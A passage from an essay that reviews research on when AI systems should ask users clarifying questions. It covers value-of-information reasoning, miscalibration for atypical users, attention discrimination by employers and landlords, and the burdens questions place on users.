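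Across seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, this belief predicted people's first choices correctly 5 to 40 percentage points more often than starting with no information. The largest gain was on real trips in London, where accuracy rose from 22% to 62%. A model fitted to other Londoners' trips reached 78%.

On three of the datasets, including the London one, the informed start lost its accuracy advantage over the uninformed start after a single observed choice. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, the language model's guesses were about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. A company could therefore survey a few dozen users once instead of relying on those guesses, and spare everyone who joined later from the questions.

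On most of the datasets, giving the language model details such as the person's age and income also made little difference. An assistant that asks newcomers for such details may be using their time and intruding on their privacy for very little benefit.

A service can use other users' histories to help fill the gaps in one user's history. The method in *From Personal to Collective* (2025) combines a user's own history with patterns from everyone else's. Adding those patterns improved results by up to 18% for the quarter of users with the shortest histories.

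### Learning from what people do

An assistant can also learn from a user's behaviour, which takes no extra effort from the user. In *InterQuest*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) first studied how people make such inferences about one another. Nine volunteers saw what nine strangers had wanted to know about several products and tried to predict what those strangers would want to know about other products. One volunteer noticed that a stranger had looked for the ingredients of dark chocolate, safety reports on yogurt and the shelf life of instant coffee, and concluded that this person worried about food safety.

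Six of the nine strangers had trouble recalling everything that mattered to them, and some only realised what they cared about once they saw the information. This is a good reason to watch what people do, since they may not know the answer to a question.

But the volunteers were sometimes unsure how far a preference extended, such as whether someone who cares about a keyboard's functions cares about every gadget's functions. Mei and colleagues therefore built a search assistant that learns mainly from behaviour and asks only where its uncertainty could most affect the result. In a study with 18 people, it inferred their interests better than two simpler versions did.

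A user's job may also indicate their expertise. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps people use a company's data software. They inferred each person's expertise from their role, partly to avoid asking too many questions, and had the assistant explain more to novices and less to experts. Thirteen people took two short timed exams, one with this version and one with the ordinary assistant.

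With the tailored version, the average score on questions where people used the assistant rose from 58% to 62%, and parts of the workload became lighter. However, the score for people with intermediate knowledge fell from 56% to 51%. Both the differences and the group are small. The researchers also noticed that some non-experts under time pressure would have preferred a quick answer to a helpful explanation. A person's role may indicate how much they know, but not how rushed they are. The researchers concluded that users also need a way to adjust the replies themselves.

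Some users show an assistant what they want by rewriting its drafts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares several ways to learn from such edits and finds that none is always best, though a combination worked best in both areas tested. Learning from edits asks no extra work of these users, but the system learns nothing from users who edit the draft in another program or put up with it as it is.

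A system that learns from behaviour spares users the effort of answering questions, but they have to put up with poorly fitting replies until it has seen enough, and they have to let it keep a record. It may have nothing to learn from if the user is a newcomer with an essay due in the morning or has turned memory off.

### Relying on the user to object

Acting first and inviting corrections was the better policy for Ben as long as he corrected more than five in six wrong replies, so the choice of policy depends heavily on how often people object. In a small study for *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they usually fix a mistake by sending a follow-up message, and 5.9% said they don't correct earlier inputs at all. The percentages fit a group of 17, in which 5.9% is one person. They also reflect what people say they typically do, which may not match how often they actually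 correct mistakes.

Interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026) were less encouraging. People tended to adjust a reply only enough to continue their task, and rarely explained what was wrong with it. Inexperienced users in particular often gave up on the assistant because they did not know they could correct it. One said ChatGPT "never asked me to".

An assistant is likely to know least about inexperienced users, so a policy of acting first could work well for regular users but badly for the people whose preferences the assistant most needs to learn. Telling newcomers that they can object would help, ideally with a specific invitation such as "I assumed you wanted a summary".

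### Questions that users can skip

An assistant can also ask its question and let the user ignore it. According to Glean's *Clarifying questions*, the company's workplace assistant asks one to three questions before a substantial task, such as making a presentation. Each question has two to four options to click and a space for another answer, and there is always a skip button. If the user skips, the assistant goes ahead with reasonable defaults, and the result reflects which questions went unanswered. The assistant doesn't ask anything before running a simple search or answering a factual question.

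This design benefits from users knowing their own stakes better than the system does. Suppose that reading the question reduces Ben's benefit by 0.02, and reading and answering it reduces his benefit by 0.1 in total. If the right reply is worth 1 to him, he answers and gains 0.30 overall. If it is worth only 0.1, answering would bring him just 0.04 before subtracting the 0.1, so he skips the question and loses only 0.02.

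Even with a skip button, the user has to read the question and decide whether to answer it. Everyone who skips gets the default, so its quality matters a lot. People who find the questions hard to understand will probably skip more often, and if the default suits the majority, those of them with unusual tastes will get a poor reply.

### People the population predicts badly

The more a system fills gaps with what it knows about other people, the worse it may do for someone unlike them. In the model of frugal and extravagant travellers, a system that asked no questions left the frugal minority with nothing. Asking a single question can even make things worse for someone who breaks the usual pattern. Suppose a newcomer wants technical terms, but no references and no long explanation. An assistant that asked no questions would be wrong only about the technical terms. If it asks about those,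 it takes the newcomer for a specialist and wrongly adds references and a long explanation.

Language models make a similar mistake when they infer people's character from their writing. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models did better for people near the middle of a trait. For people at the extremes, the models often gave answers close to the centre, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. More text did not reliably reduce the errors. The study used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and measured personality rather than what someone wants from a reply. Still, it shows how an acceptable average error can hide poor guesses about unusual people.

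Such people may also leave before the system has learned about them. In the mathematical model in *Stay or Stray* (2026), once the majority's share of users passes a threshold, the system adapts to the majority and people with minority tastes eventually stop using it.

*P-GenRM* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a method that predicts which replies people prefer. The method's accuracy was 65.3% when every case counted equally and 65.2% when every group of similar users counted equally, however small the group. It was therefore about as accurate for small groups as for large ones. These averages would not reveal a person who is unlike the rest of their group.

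CAPE's results do not settle the matter, because Bose and colleagues don't break them down by how unusual a user is. They removed preferences that fewer than three users held, so the test left out the rarest ones. They also removed the most common preferences, which makes the high scores more impressive, but an average of 80.8 could still include some users whom the system served very badly. The researchers point out that a reply designed for the average user fails people who differ from the average.

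The most direct evidence comes from *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small Llama model on many people's past answers to political surveys and school mathematics questions, and on a version of the game Twenty Questions. For each new case, the model chose a few questions from a list of 20 and then predicted the answers to five others. The researchers compared questions chosen for their information gain with questions chosen at random, and separately examined answers that less than 30% of the population would give.

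Choosing questions well helped most with these rare answers. The percentage gain in accuracy over random questions was about five times as large for rare political opinions as for opinions in general. For school mathematics and the game twenty questions, it was more than ten times as large. A well-chosen question can reveal that a pupil struggles with something most pupils find easy, which is hard to spot with random questions.

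This may explain why the choice of question seemed to matter so little for CAPE, whose scores are averages over all users. If careful selection helps mainly the exceptions, it will barely change the average. In that case, an assistant that asks only one or two questions has good reason to use them to find out whether the user is an exception, and to infer the ordinary preferences.

The assistant needs suitable training to do this. When Wang and colleagues had the same Llama model choose questions by information gain without that training, its accuracy on the rare answers in twenty questions was almost 15% lower than with random questions.

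## Whether a system can tell whom it knows least

Nearly every rule for choosing whom to question starts from the system's own belief about each user. If that belief is wrong, the system can overlook the users who most need a question.

Suppose that Ben is new and the system has only the population prior for him. Of 1,000 newcomers, 950 want S, so the system assigns a 95% probability to Ben wanting S. But 100 of the newcomers write in Ben's dialect, and only 50 of those want S, while the other 900 all do. By the value-of-information formula, the system values a question to Ben at 0.05, as it did for Ana, and sends S without asking. The question is really worth 0.50, because S is wrong for half the people who write in his dialect. Ben would get 0.90 if the system asked, but he can expect only 0.50 if it doesn't.

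The 95% is correct across all newcomers. Statisticians call such a system calibrated, meaning that the things it gives a 95% probability turn out to be true 95% of the time. The error appears only when somebody looks at Ben's group separately.

A rule that gives extra weight to badly served people also misses Ben, because the system estimates that he is doing as well as Ana. Asking everyone the same number of questions would reach him, but only because that policy ignores the system's estimates. If Ben doesn't complain about the summary, the system gets no evidence that its estimate was wrong. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a similar problem, called a learning trap, in which employers can learn too little about the skills of workers from a group they already rate badly.

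### How well language models judge people

A language model that recognises Ben's group may make a different mistake by treating everyone in it as alike. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with answers from models simulating the respondents. In American data, political views accounted for about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

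*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave models each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Within a party, the spread of the models' answers was between 41% and 91% of the spread of the respondents' real answers. A system that formed its beliefs about users this way would be much too sure of its guesses about a conservative with atypical views.

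Models seem to rely on such assumptions most when they have little other information. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found that the average bias between social groups was 0.19 when models had only vague descriptions of students, and 0.07 when they had concrete measures of performance. A user the system knows little about is like the vaguely described student.

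Some of the evidence points the other way. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) asked models directly for the spread of opinion within a group, and the models overstated how varied ideological groups are. That error would lead a system to ask too many questions. Small groups are also not always the worst predicted. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger errors for groups that carried more weight. The gaps between groups can also be small. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the average match between five models' estimates and real opinions was 85.1 out of 100 for adults under 30 and 82.7 for those aged 65 or over.

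Whether a system asks also depends on its confidence in its guess. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested how well models predict what a person on a Luxembourgish platform would "like" next. Off-the-shelf models assigned high confidence to their errors, although further training improved both their accuracy and their confidence. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict which outputs the users of a personalised research assistant would dislike. Although the models had the same material as the users, they did no better than always giving the most common answer.

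When guessing writers' ages in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok tended to be more confident when they were wrong. An assistant with this flaw that asked clarifying questions only when its confidence was low would tend to question users it had judged correctly and proceed without asking those it had misjudged.

Several studies compare models' confidence across languages, cultures or identities, but they use factual questions. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), the mismatch between confidence and accuracy was larger for low-resource languages, which have little training text. In one comparison it was 36.6 points, against 17.4 for high-resource languages. On *MSQA* (2026), a test of knowledge about particular cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. In *Calibrated?* (2026), mentions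 of sexual orientation or religion made models' confidence on medical questions less reliable, and cues about sexual orientation affected even GPT-5.1, the most robust model tested. None of these studies measured whether confidence is equally reliable across groups when a model decides whether to ask a clarifying question, but their results make it risky to assume that it is.

### Mistaking a lot of information for enough

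A system may also misjudge people it has plenty of data on. In *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when they have enough information to decide. They used medical scoring systems such as one for stroke risk, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk. Knowing that a patient is 80 and has heart failure is therefore enough to decide. But if a patient has high blood pressure and no heart failure or diabetes, those three facts aren't enough, because age or an earlier stroke could still bring the total to two or more.

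Each of the 1,080 test items paired a case that the facts settled with one that they left open, and the model had to pick the settled one. The researchers then added one more relevant fact to the open case without settling it. This made all five models more likely to wrongly pick the open case. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 34% to 53%. At each model's highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5's error rate rose only from 2% to 5%, but Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 12.5% to 23%.

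If a model judges how well it knows a user by how much information it has about them, it will mistake a long history for a sufficient one. It would then never ask a daily user whose preferred response length varies from day to day how long a response they want. It would also ask a newcomer unnecessary questions, even if their first message contained everything it needed.

A model that can recognise an ambiguity may still not act on it. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models often identified a request as ambiguous when asked to analyse it, but rarely asked a clarifying question when answering it. Retrieved background material made them less likely to ask, whether or not the request was ambiguous. An assistant's memory is similar material, so it may also make the assistant less likely to ask, even when the memory doesn't contain the answer.

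### Whose files employers and landlords read

The evidence is better on how people decide whom to look into. For *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues replied to real advertisements for flats and jobs, posing as fictitious applicants, and tracked whether landlords and employers read about the applicants. The figures here come from the 2014 working paper.

In the Czech Republic the applicant was named Jiří Hájek, Phan Quyet Nguyen or Gejza Horváth, which signal the white majority, the Asian minority and the Roma minority respectively. In Germany the names were typical of the majority or of people with Turkish roots. Names can also suggest social class, so people may not have been reacting to ethnicity alone.

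Each tracked email contained a link that identified its recipient. In the housing experiment, the link led to a personal website with five closed boxes, covering age, education, job, marital status and smoking, and the software recorded which ones the landlord opened. Czech employers got a link to a CV with buttons for further details. German employers who clicked saw a server error, which let the researchers count how many tried again or wrote to ask for the CV.

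| Market | Applicant's name | Opened the link | Invited the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech flats | Majority | 33% | 72% |
| Czech flats | Asian | 38% | 49% |
| Czech flats | Roma | 44% | 49% |
| Czech jobs | Majority | 63% | 14% |
| Czech jobs | Asian | 47% | 5% |
| Czech jobs | Roma | 66% | 8% |
| German jobs | Majority | 81% | Not measured |
| German jobs | Turkish | 75% | Not measured |

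Minority applicants got fewer invitations in both the Czech rental and job markets. But landlords read more about them than about majority applicants, while employers read less about applicants with Asian or Turkish names. In Germany, this gap in reading widened when employers had to make the extra effort of writing to ask for a CV, with 31% asking for the majority applicant's and 19% for the Turkish applicant's.

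Bartoš and colleagues explain the reversal with a model of rational inattention, the theory that people choose how much to find out by weighing the benefit against the effort. An employer begins with the average quality of the applicant's group, $\bar q_G$, and can read the file to get a noisy signal $y$ about the individual. The employer's new estimate is

$$\hat q = (1-\xi)\,\bar q_G + \xi\,y, \qquad \xi = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

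Here $\sigma_G^2$ is how much people in the group vary, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise in the signal. Reading the record more closely reduces the noise, which raises $\xi$ and gives the individual's own record more influence. The employer accepts anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. Reading is worth the effort only if it could move the estimate across the threshold, so the further a group's average lies from the threshold, the less the employer reads.

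Suppose an employer rejects most applicants, and expects 15% of one group and 5% of another to be good enough. Reading a file could reverse the rejection in 15% of cases for the first group but only 5% for the second, so the employer reads the first group's files. Suppose a landlord accepts most applicants, and expects 80% of one group and 55% of another to be suitable. Reading a file could reverse the acceptance in 20% of cases for the first group and 45% for the second, so the landlord reads the files of the group with the worse reputation.

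The housing results fit this account. When landlords knew only an applicant's name, they invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants, so their decisions about minority applicants were closer to an even split. Adding a sentence about a steady job and a college degree raised the minority rate by 15 percentage points and left the majority rate unchanged. The Roma applicant's result in the job market doesn't fit, because employers read his CV as often as the majority applicant's but invited him less often. The researchers also acknowledge that the two markets differ in ways other than selectivity.

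### When people find out too little

A rational employer in this model can be unfair but still gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025), in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, found that people fall short of this. In their online experiment in March 2023, 3,200 evaluators judged whether candidates had scored in the top half on a short maths and science test. The evaluators knew each candidate's gender and the shares of men and women in the pool who had done so. Half of the evaluators could buy up to five signals about each candidate, each correct 75% of the time, and the other half had to view all five.

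A correct verdict could earn evaluators $7 and a wrong one 50 cents, and each signal they bought took 5 cents off the bonus. For a candidate from a group in which 60% had succeeded, the first signal raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 75%, worth about 98 cents. Someone who weighed that benefit against the cost would always have bought at least three signals. The evaluators bought 2.3 on average, and none in a quarter of cases. Their verdicts were correct 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the signals were compulsory.

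The evaluators showed no overall bias against women or men, but an irrelevant comparison did influence them. When they could choose how many signals to buy, they passed 61% of candidates from a group with a 60% success rate if the other group had the same rate, but 67% if the other group's rate was 40%. Evaluators who bought no signals about a candidate relied about twice as heavily on this comparison in their first impressions as those who bought some. The people with the most distorted beliefs were therefore the least likely to look for evidence against those beliefs, as also happens when a system assigns 95% to Ben.

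### How the default decides who gets a question

An assistant that follows the value-of-information rule will reproduce the employers' and landlords' pattern, because it, like them, seeks information according to whether an answer could overturn its default. Suppose an assistant gives exact drug doses only to people it believes are health workers, and the right reply is worth 1 to everyone. It estimates that 5% of people with one writing style are health workers, and 30% of people with another. Its default is to refuse, so a question is worth 0.05 for the first group and 0.30 for the second. If having to answer a question reduces that value by 0.1, the assistant questions only the second group and refuses a nurse in the first without a chance to explain.

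If a hospital offers the same assistant to its staff and visitors, the estimates might be 70% and 95%. The assistant now gives the doses by default and questions only the first group. That group got no questions in the other service, although the assistant rates its members as less likely to be health workers in both. A designer who wants to know whether little-known users will get too few questions or too many should therefore look first at what the assistant does when it doesn't ask.

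### Checking the estimates

A system can catch a mistaken belief by questioning some users at random, regardless of what it expects to gain. If it asks 50 of the 1,000 newcomers which reply they want, about five of them will write in Ben's dialect. If 95% of that group really wanted S, the chance that two or more of the five would choose A would be about 2%. Because the group is evenly split, the chance is 81%. The check leaves the 50 people worse off by 2.5 in total, after subtracting what those like Ben gain. If it exposes the error, the system can question the other 95 people in the group and leave them better off by 38 in total.

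This works only if somebody sorts the answers by dialect, because 47 or 48 of the 50 people overall would choose S, just as the system expected. A company that sorted the answers in fifty different ways would get about one false alarm by chance, and sorting would not reveal people whose unusual tastes go with no recognisable trait.

A random question may not help Ben either. If his answers are right only 70% of the time and he says he wants A, the system's estimate of the chance that he wants S falls from 95% to 89%, and it still sends S. He would have to say A four times in a row to change the reply. Until the company corrects the prior, his answers mainly help later users.

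The system could instead hold wider beliefs about unfamiliar users, treating them as less predictable than its data suggest. In the model of Bartoš and colleagues, a wider belief increases attention whether the default is to accept or reject. Lowering the 95% to 80% for every newcomer would raise the estimated value of a question to 0.20, so the system would ask them all. The 100 people like Ben would gain 40 in total, but the other 900 would lose 90, so this is worthwhile only if gains to Ben's group count more than 2.25 times as much as losses to the others. It works better if the system can widen its beliefs for fewer people. If it did so only for 200 people whose writing was unlike most of its data, including everyone in Ben's group, the gain would still be 40 and the loss only 10.

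Coffman and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to gather a minimum amount of information about everyone. Requiring an assistant to ask every new user a question has the same drawback as lowering the 95% for all of them.

Companies can also audit the system group by group. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such an audit for clarifying questions. The researchers gave models invented job applications, loan requests and medical cases that were identical except for a name suggesting race and gender. In one condition, the model could request one more piece of information before deciding, so the researchers could compare how often it did so for different names. However, the model never received the information, and it was judging applicants rather than finding out what a user wanted.

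Their work also shows how easily an audit can mislead. In an early draft, they compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, got a ratio of about 2.4, and interpreted it as a substantial disparity. They later proved that chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25, because six numbers nearly always have a wider spread than two numbers do.

An audit needs realistic requests from the groups it studies. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends collecting them from users, or else rewriting a company's published sample prompts in other dialects. Rewriting the prompts would show whether a chatbot understands a dialect, but not whether people who speak that dialect want different things.

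Correcting a system's confidence for each group has limits too. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its method may not protect groups missing from the data used for the correction. Such corrections also leave differences within a group untouched. In the study of simulated party members, adjusting the answers for each party removed the exaggerated gap between parties but could not restore the patterns of opinion that the models had missed within each party.

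Counting questions is not enough to detect the problem, either. Coffman and colleagues' evaluators bought similar numbers of signals in every pool, yet they misjudged untypical candidates more often when the two groups differed. Ben's assistant asks newcomers no questions, so an audit that compared how often it questioned each group would find no difference. An auditor would have to find out what a sample of users in each group wanted and compare it with what the assistant was about to send.

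## What questions cost the people who answer them

A system that could identify exactly which users it knows least would still need to know how much its questions bother them. In most of the examples so far, Ben and everyone else each lose 0.1 by answering. That figure is invented, and it combines several effects. Answering takes time and effort, may reveal a private fact, and can leave a person feeling misunderstood. It can also change how carefully the person checks the reply that follows.

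### Time and effort

For experienced users, a well-made question seems to take little effort to answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an assistant asked 90 people pairs of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, such as which smart lock to buy. When asked whether answering took extra effort, people gave an average rating of 2.8 out of 7, and 17% agreed that it did. The researchers had picked the best of three candidates for each question, and 91% of people found the questions relevant.

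Worse questions do more harm. *Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) had 89 people search the web, some of them with a clarifying question above the results. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue in Washington State, a good question was which Bellevue they meant. A poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Average satisfaction was 3.65 out of 5 for people who saw only good questions, 3.33 for those who saw none, and 3.00 for those who saw only poor ones. People found about 2.0 correct results a minute with only good questions, and 1.7 with none. When a question of some kind came with every search, the rate fell to between 1.2 and 1.4, and sessions took more than 50% longer.

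Satisfaction ratings varied a lot from person to person, and the paper does not mark the differences between the ratings as statistically significant. Contrary to the overall pattern, people who saw only poor questions found correct results slightly faster than people who saw none, perhaps because they ignored most of the questions. According to Zheng and colleagues, later research by Gyuyeon Jung and colleagues (2026) found that clarifying questions can raise trust in an assistant while demanding more mental effort.

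Nearly all the participants in Zou and Zheng's experiments were native English speakers, and all were online volunteers. There is much less evidence about people an assistant is likely to know poorly, and most of it comes from other kinds of questioning.

Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026), in *Helping the Helper*, showed 34 older adults follow-up questions that GPT-4o, now an old model, had written about problems with phones and tablets. Participants thought they could answer 80% of the questions and might be able to answer another 10%. Those less skilled with mobile devices found the questions harder (the correlation between skill and ease was 0.56). The full range of difficulty is probably wider, because participants rated questions about other people's problems and none were real beginners. But people who find questions hard may also gain a lot from them. The same researchers found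 that when a system clarified and reworded older people's requests for help, the share of correct solutions rose from 35% to 69%.

Some people don't answer at all. In *Real Learner Data Matters*, a 2024 study of deaf and hard-of-hearing learners, seven participants answered none of a chatbot's questions, and their conversations ended. An assistant that won't act without an answer gives such a person nothing, whereas a guess would have given someone like Ben 0.60.

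Each question may also take more effort than the last. For *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, Maurya (2026) asked 315 married women in rural India the same ten questions; 38% of the women had no formal schooling. The second question got 3.5% fewer answers than the first, and the tenth got 27% fewer than the ninth. The survey began with the woman's age and ended with who decides whether she will have another child, so fatigue is hard to separate from embarrassment. Either way, a formula that subtracts the same 0.1 for every question would understate the burden of a long series. Ben's seven or eight questions subtracted about 0.76 at that flat rate, and could easily subtract more.

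### Private facts

People differ widely in how much they mind disclosing personal information. *Personalization in Practice*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports an experiment in which volunteers asked their own chatbots for five cuisines. As part of it, the researchers asked ChatGPT users to share whatever the assistant had stored about them, and offered a random half an extra $0.40 to do so. Among people whose memory bank had anything in it, 21% of those offered no extra money shared it, compared with 44% of those offered the $0.40. Everyone had to open the memory bank whether or not they shared it, so most of the reluctance was probably about privacy rather than effort.

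About a fifth of these people would apparently make the disclosure for free, and nearly another quarter would do so for 40 cents. More than half wanted more money or would not do it at all. They were dealing with researchers, though, and might feel differently about telling an assistant.

The same question can be a heavy burden for one person and almost none for another. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. One participant, who otherwise felt positive about chatbots, would not tell one his gender or sexual orientation in case the government was tracking transgender people. "I try not to leave a record", he wrote. Another asked a chatbot about sexual orientation because they were still in the closet and did not want to ask a friend. A system that knew only that both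 belonged to a sexual or gender minority could not tell which of them would mind being asked about it. The survey covered what people choose to reveal, but not how they react when the chatbot brings the subject up.

The people who would benefit most from an AI system knowing more about them may also risk the most by telling it. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT suggested a dating app aimed at queer people to only 14 of 77 queer users. Asking about orientation might have improved the suggestions for many of the others, but their answers would have put a sensitive fact on record. Black participants worried more than white participants, and women more than men, about getting both generic and stereotyped replies. For someone with both worries, answering any personal question risks a stereotyped reply, and not answering risks a generic one.

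### Being misunderstood

A good question can make people feel understood. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people rated how well the assistant understood their requirements and preferences at 5.4 out of 7 if it had asked them questions, and at 4.9 if it had not.

It is probably different when a system makes people repeat themselves. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) questioned 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson about speech recognition. When it failed to understand them, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using it. Many slowed down, spoke louder or changed their words. More than a quarter said using it made them self-conscious about their speech. Some blamed themselves even though they knew the designers had not had them in mind, and one said, "I feel inadequate speaking my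 own first language".

The study had no comparison group of people who speak standard American English, so it can't show how much more often these speakers have to repeat themselves. It also concerned recognition failures, and a typed question about the length of a summary is much milder. But an assistant that misreads a dialect will sometimes ask about something the user has already made clear, and the user may feel much as the study's participants did. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) adds that a person who stutters and also speaks a regional dialect faces both problems at once. In *Designing for Harm Reduction* (2024), multicultural users of voice assistants said other people blamed them for the assistant's mistakes.

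Even so, 75.5% of respondents to Liang and Wassink's survey were willing to record samples of their speech to improve the technology. They may mind the effort less when they expect it to fix the problem.

A question can also make people feel doubted, as an identity check may for an honest person claiming public benefits. None of these researchers measured whether an assistant's clarifying questions cause this feeling, or cause it more often in people the assistant knows poorly.

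### Checking less after answering

The least obvious burden comes after the reply arrives. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three tasks each from a set of six, including renting a flat, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each task involved three smaller decisions, each with a stated requirement and a preference left open. A smart lock, for example, had to be installed within a week, but whether to fit it oneself or hire somebody was left open.

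Half the people got a reply immediately. The other half first answered questions about two of the three open preferences, and the reply then followed their choices. Everybody got one correct reply and two that each broke one stated requirement. A faulty reply might suit a person who wanted to fit the lock themselves but recommend a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. People could catch the error by comparing the reply with the requirements, which stayed on screen.

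| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies in which people pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Felt that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
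| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in how often people pointed out the fault. People's general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups.

People who had answered questions accepted more of the correct replies and asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences. They also spent about 46 seconds less per task reading and evaluating replies, which may well be longer than it takes to answer two multiple-choice questions. For someone who nearly always gets correct replies, the questions could save time overall.

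But people also left more faults uncorrected, mostly on the subjects the assistant had asked about. Without questions, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 57% of cases. With questions, they did so in 72% of cases if the fault concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, and in 59% if it concerned the subject it had not raised. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once people have stated a preference and see it in the reply, they treat that part of the task as settled. People may also leave faults in because the reply closely fits their wishes, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

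Across all the faulty replies, the questions raised the share of people who left the faulty paragraph alone from 57% to 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the effect is real, and one reply in five contains a fault that causes the user a loss of 1, a rough estimate of the further expected loss from the two questions is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018. This is small compared with the 0.2 that Ben loses by answering them. If the fault would cause him a loss of 10, the further expected loss is 0.18, nearly as much as the trouble of answering, even if the questions concerned something trivial.

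Questions probably do less harm where people hardly check anyway. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements. Its purchases were also imaginary, and people may check more carefully when spending their own money.

The people an assistant questions most may also check its replies least, but this is an inference that no experiment has tested. Zheng and colleagues compared two questions with none, so their results don't show whether ten would make people more careless than two. Most of their participants also used AI daily or weekly, unlike many little-known users. Still, if people relax mainly about the subjects they have answered questions on, someone who answers questions about most of a request will check few parts of the reply closely. Ana, who gets no questions, would keep checking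 the replies she gets. If the assistant also misreads Ben's messages more often, he would get replies with more faults and catch fewer of them.

### When answering costs Ben more than he gains

Suppose answering takes 0.5 off what Ben gets, because he reads English slowly or would rather keep the answer to himself. Before that burden is subtracted, the question is still worth 0.40 to him. A system that takes his burden into account will not ask, so he stays at 0.60, well behind Ana's 0.95. A system that subtracts 0.1 for everybody will ask. It will send Ben the right reply and record a result of 0.90, but he will end up with 0.50.

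The system therefore serves him badly if it spares him questions, but asking them burdens him more than it helps him. Giving extra weight to his welfare doesn't solve this, just as it didn't with his small request. Many of the people the system knows least may well be in his position, because a language barrier or a reason for secrecy keeps the system from learning about them and also makes its questions harder to answer.

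The system will rarely know how much a particular person loses by answering. Suppose there are 100 newcomers like Ben, and half of them lose 0.1 by answering while half lose 0.5. The average loss is 0.3, which is less than the benefit of 0.40, so a system that uses the average asks them all. Fifty have a net gain of 0.30 each, and the other fifty have a net loss of 0.10 each. If 80 of the 100 lost 0.5, the average would be 0.42 and the system would ask nobody. The remaining 20 would then each miss out on a net gain of 0.30 because the system judged them by the group's average.

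A skip button lets people decide for themselves whether to answer, but how much it helps depends on what makes the question burdensome. Someone who doesn't want to disclose a fact can read the question and skip it, and may end up only 0.02 worse off. For someone who struggles to read, reading the question is a large part of the effort. If reading makes up a fifth of their 0.5 burden, as it did of Ben's 0.1 in the earlier example, they end up 0.10 worse off whether they skip the question or answer it.

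### Making questions cheaper

The solution is to find a question that is less trouble to answer. Asking becomes worthwhile if Ben's burden falls below 0.40. At 0.2, for example, he would end up with 0.80.

A less informative question can even be better. Suppose the assistant could ask Ben a vaguer question that takes only 0.1 off what he gets but identifies the right reply only 85% of the time. That question is worth 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and Ben ends up with 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. A rule that always chose the most informative question would have picked the precise one and left him with 0.50.

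When answering a question would reveal something private, the assistant can ask what the reply should include instead of asking about the person. For a recipe, it can ask whether to leave out gluten without asking whether the user has coeliac disease. For dating apps, it may not need to ask anything, because it can list general apps alongside those aimed at queer people. The assistant could also promise not to store the answer. That might reassure someone who tries not to leave a record, if they believed the promise, but the assistant would have to ask again next time.

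Open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions take different amounts of effort to answer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains an assistant to use all three and to adapt what it asks as users answer or reject its questions. Offering options also spares people from having to find the right technical word, which many of the older adults in the research by Sharifi and colleagues struggled to do.

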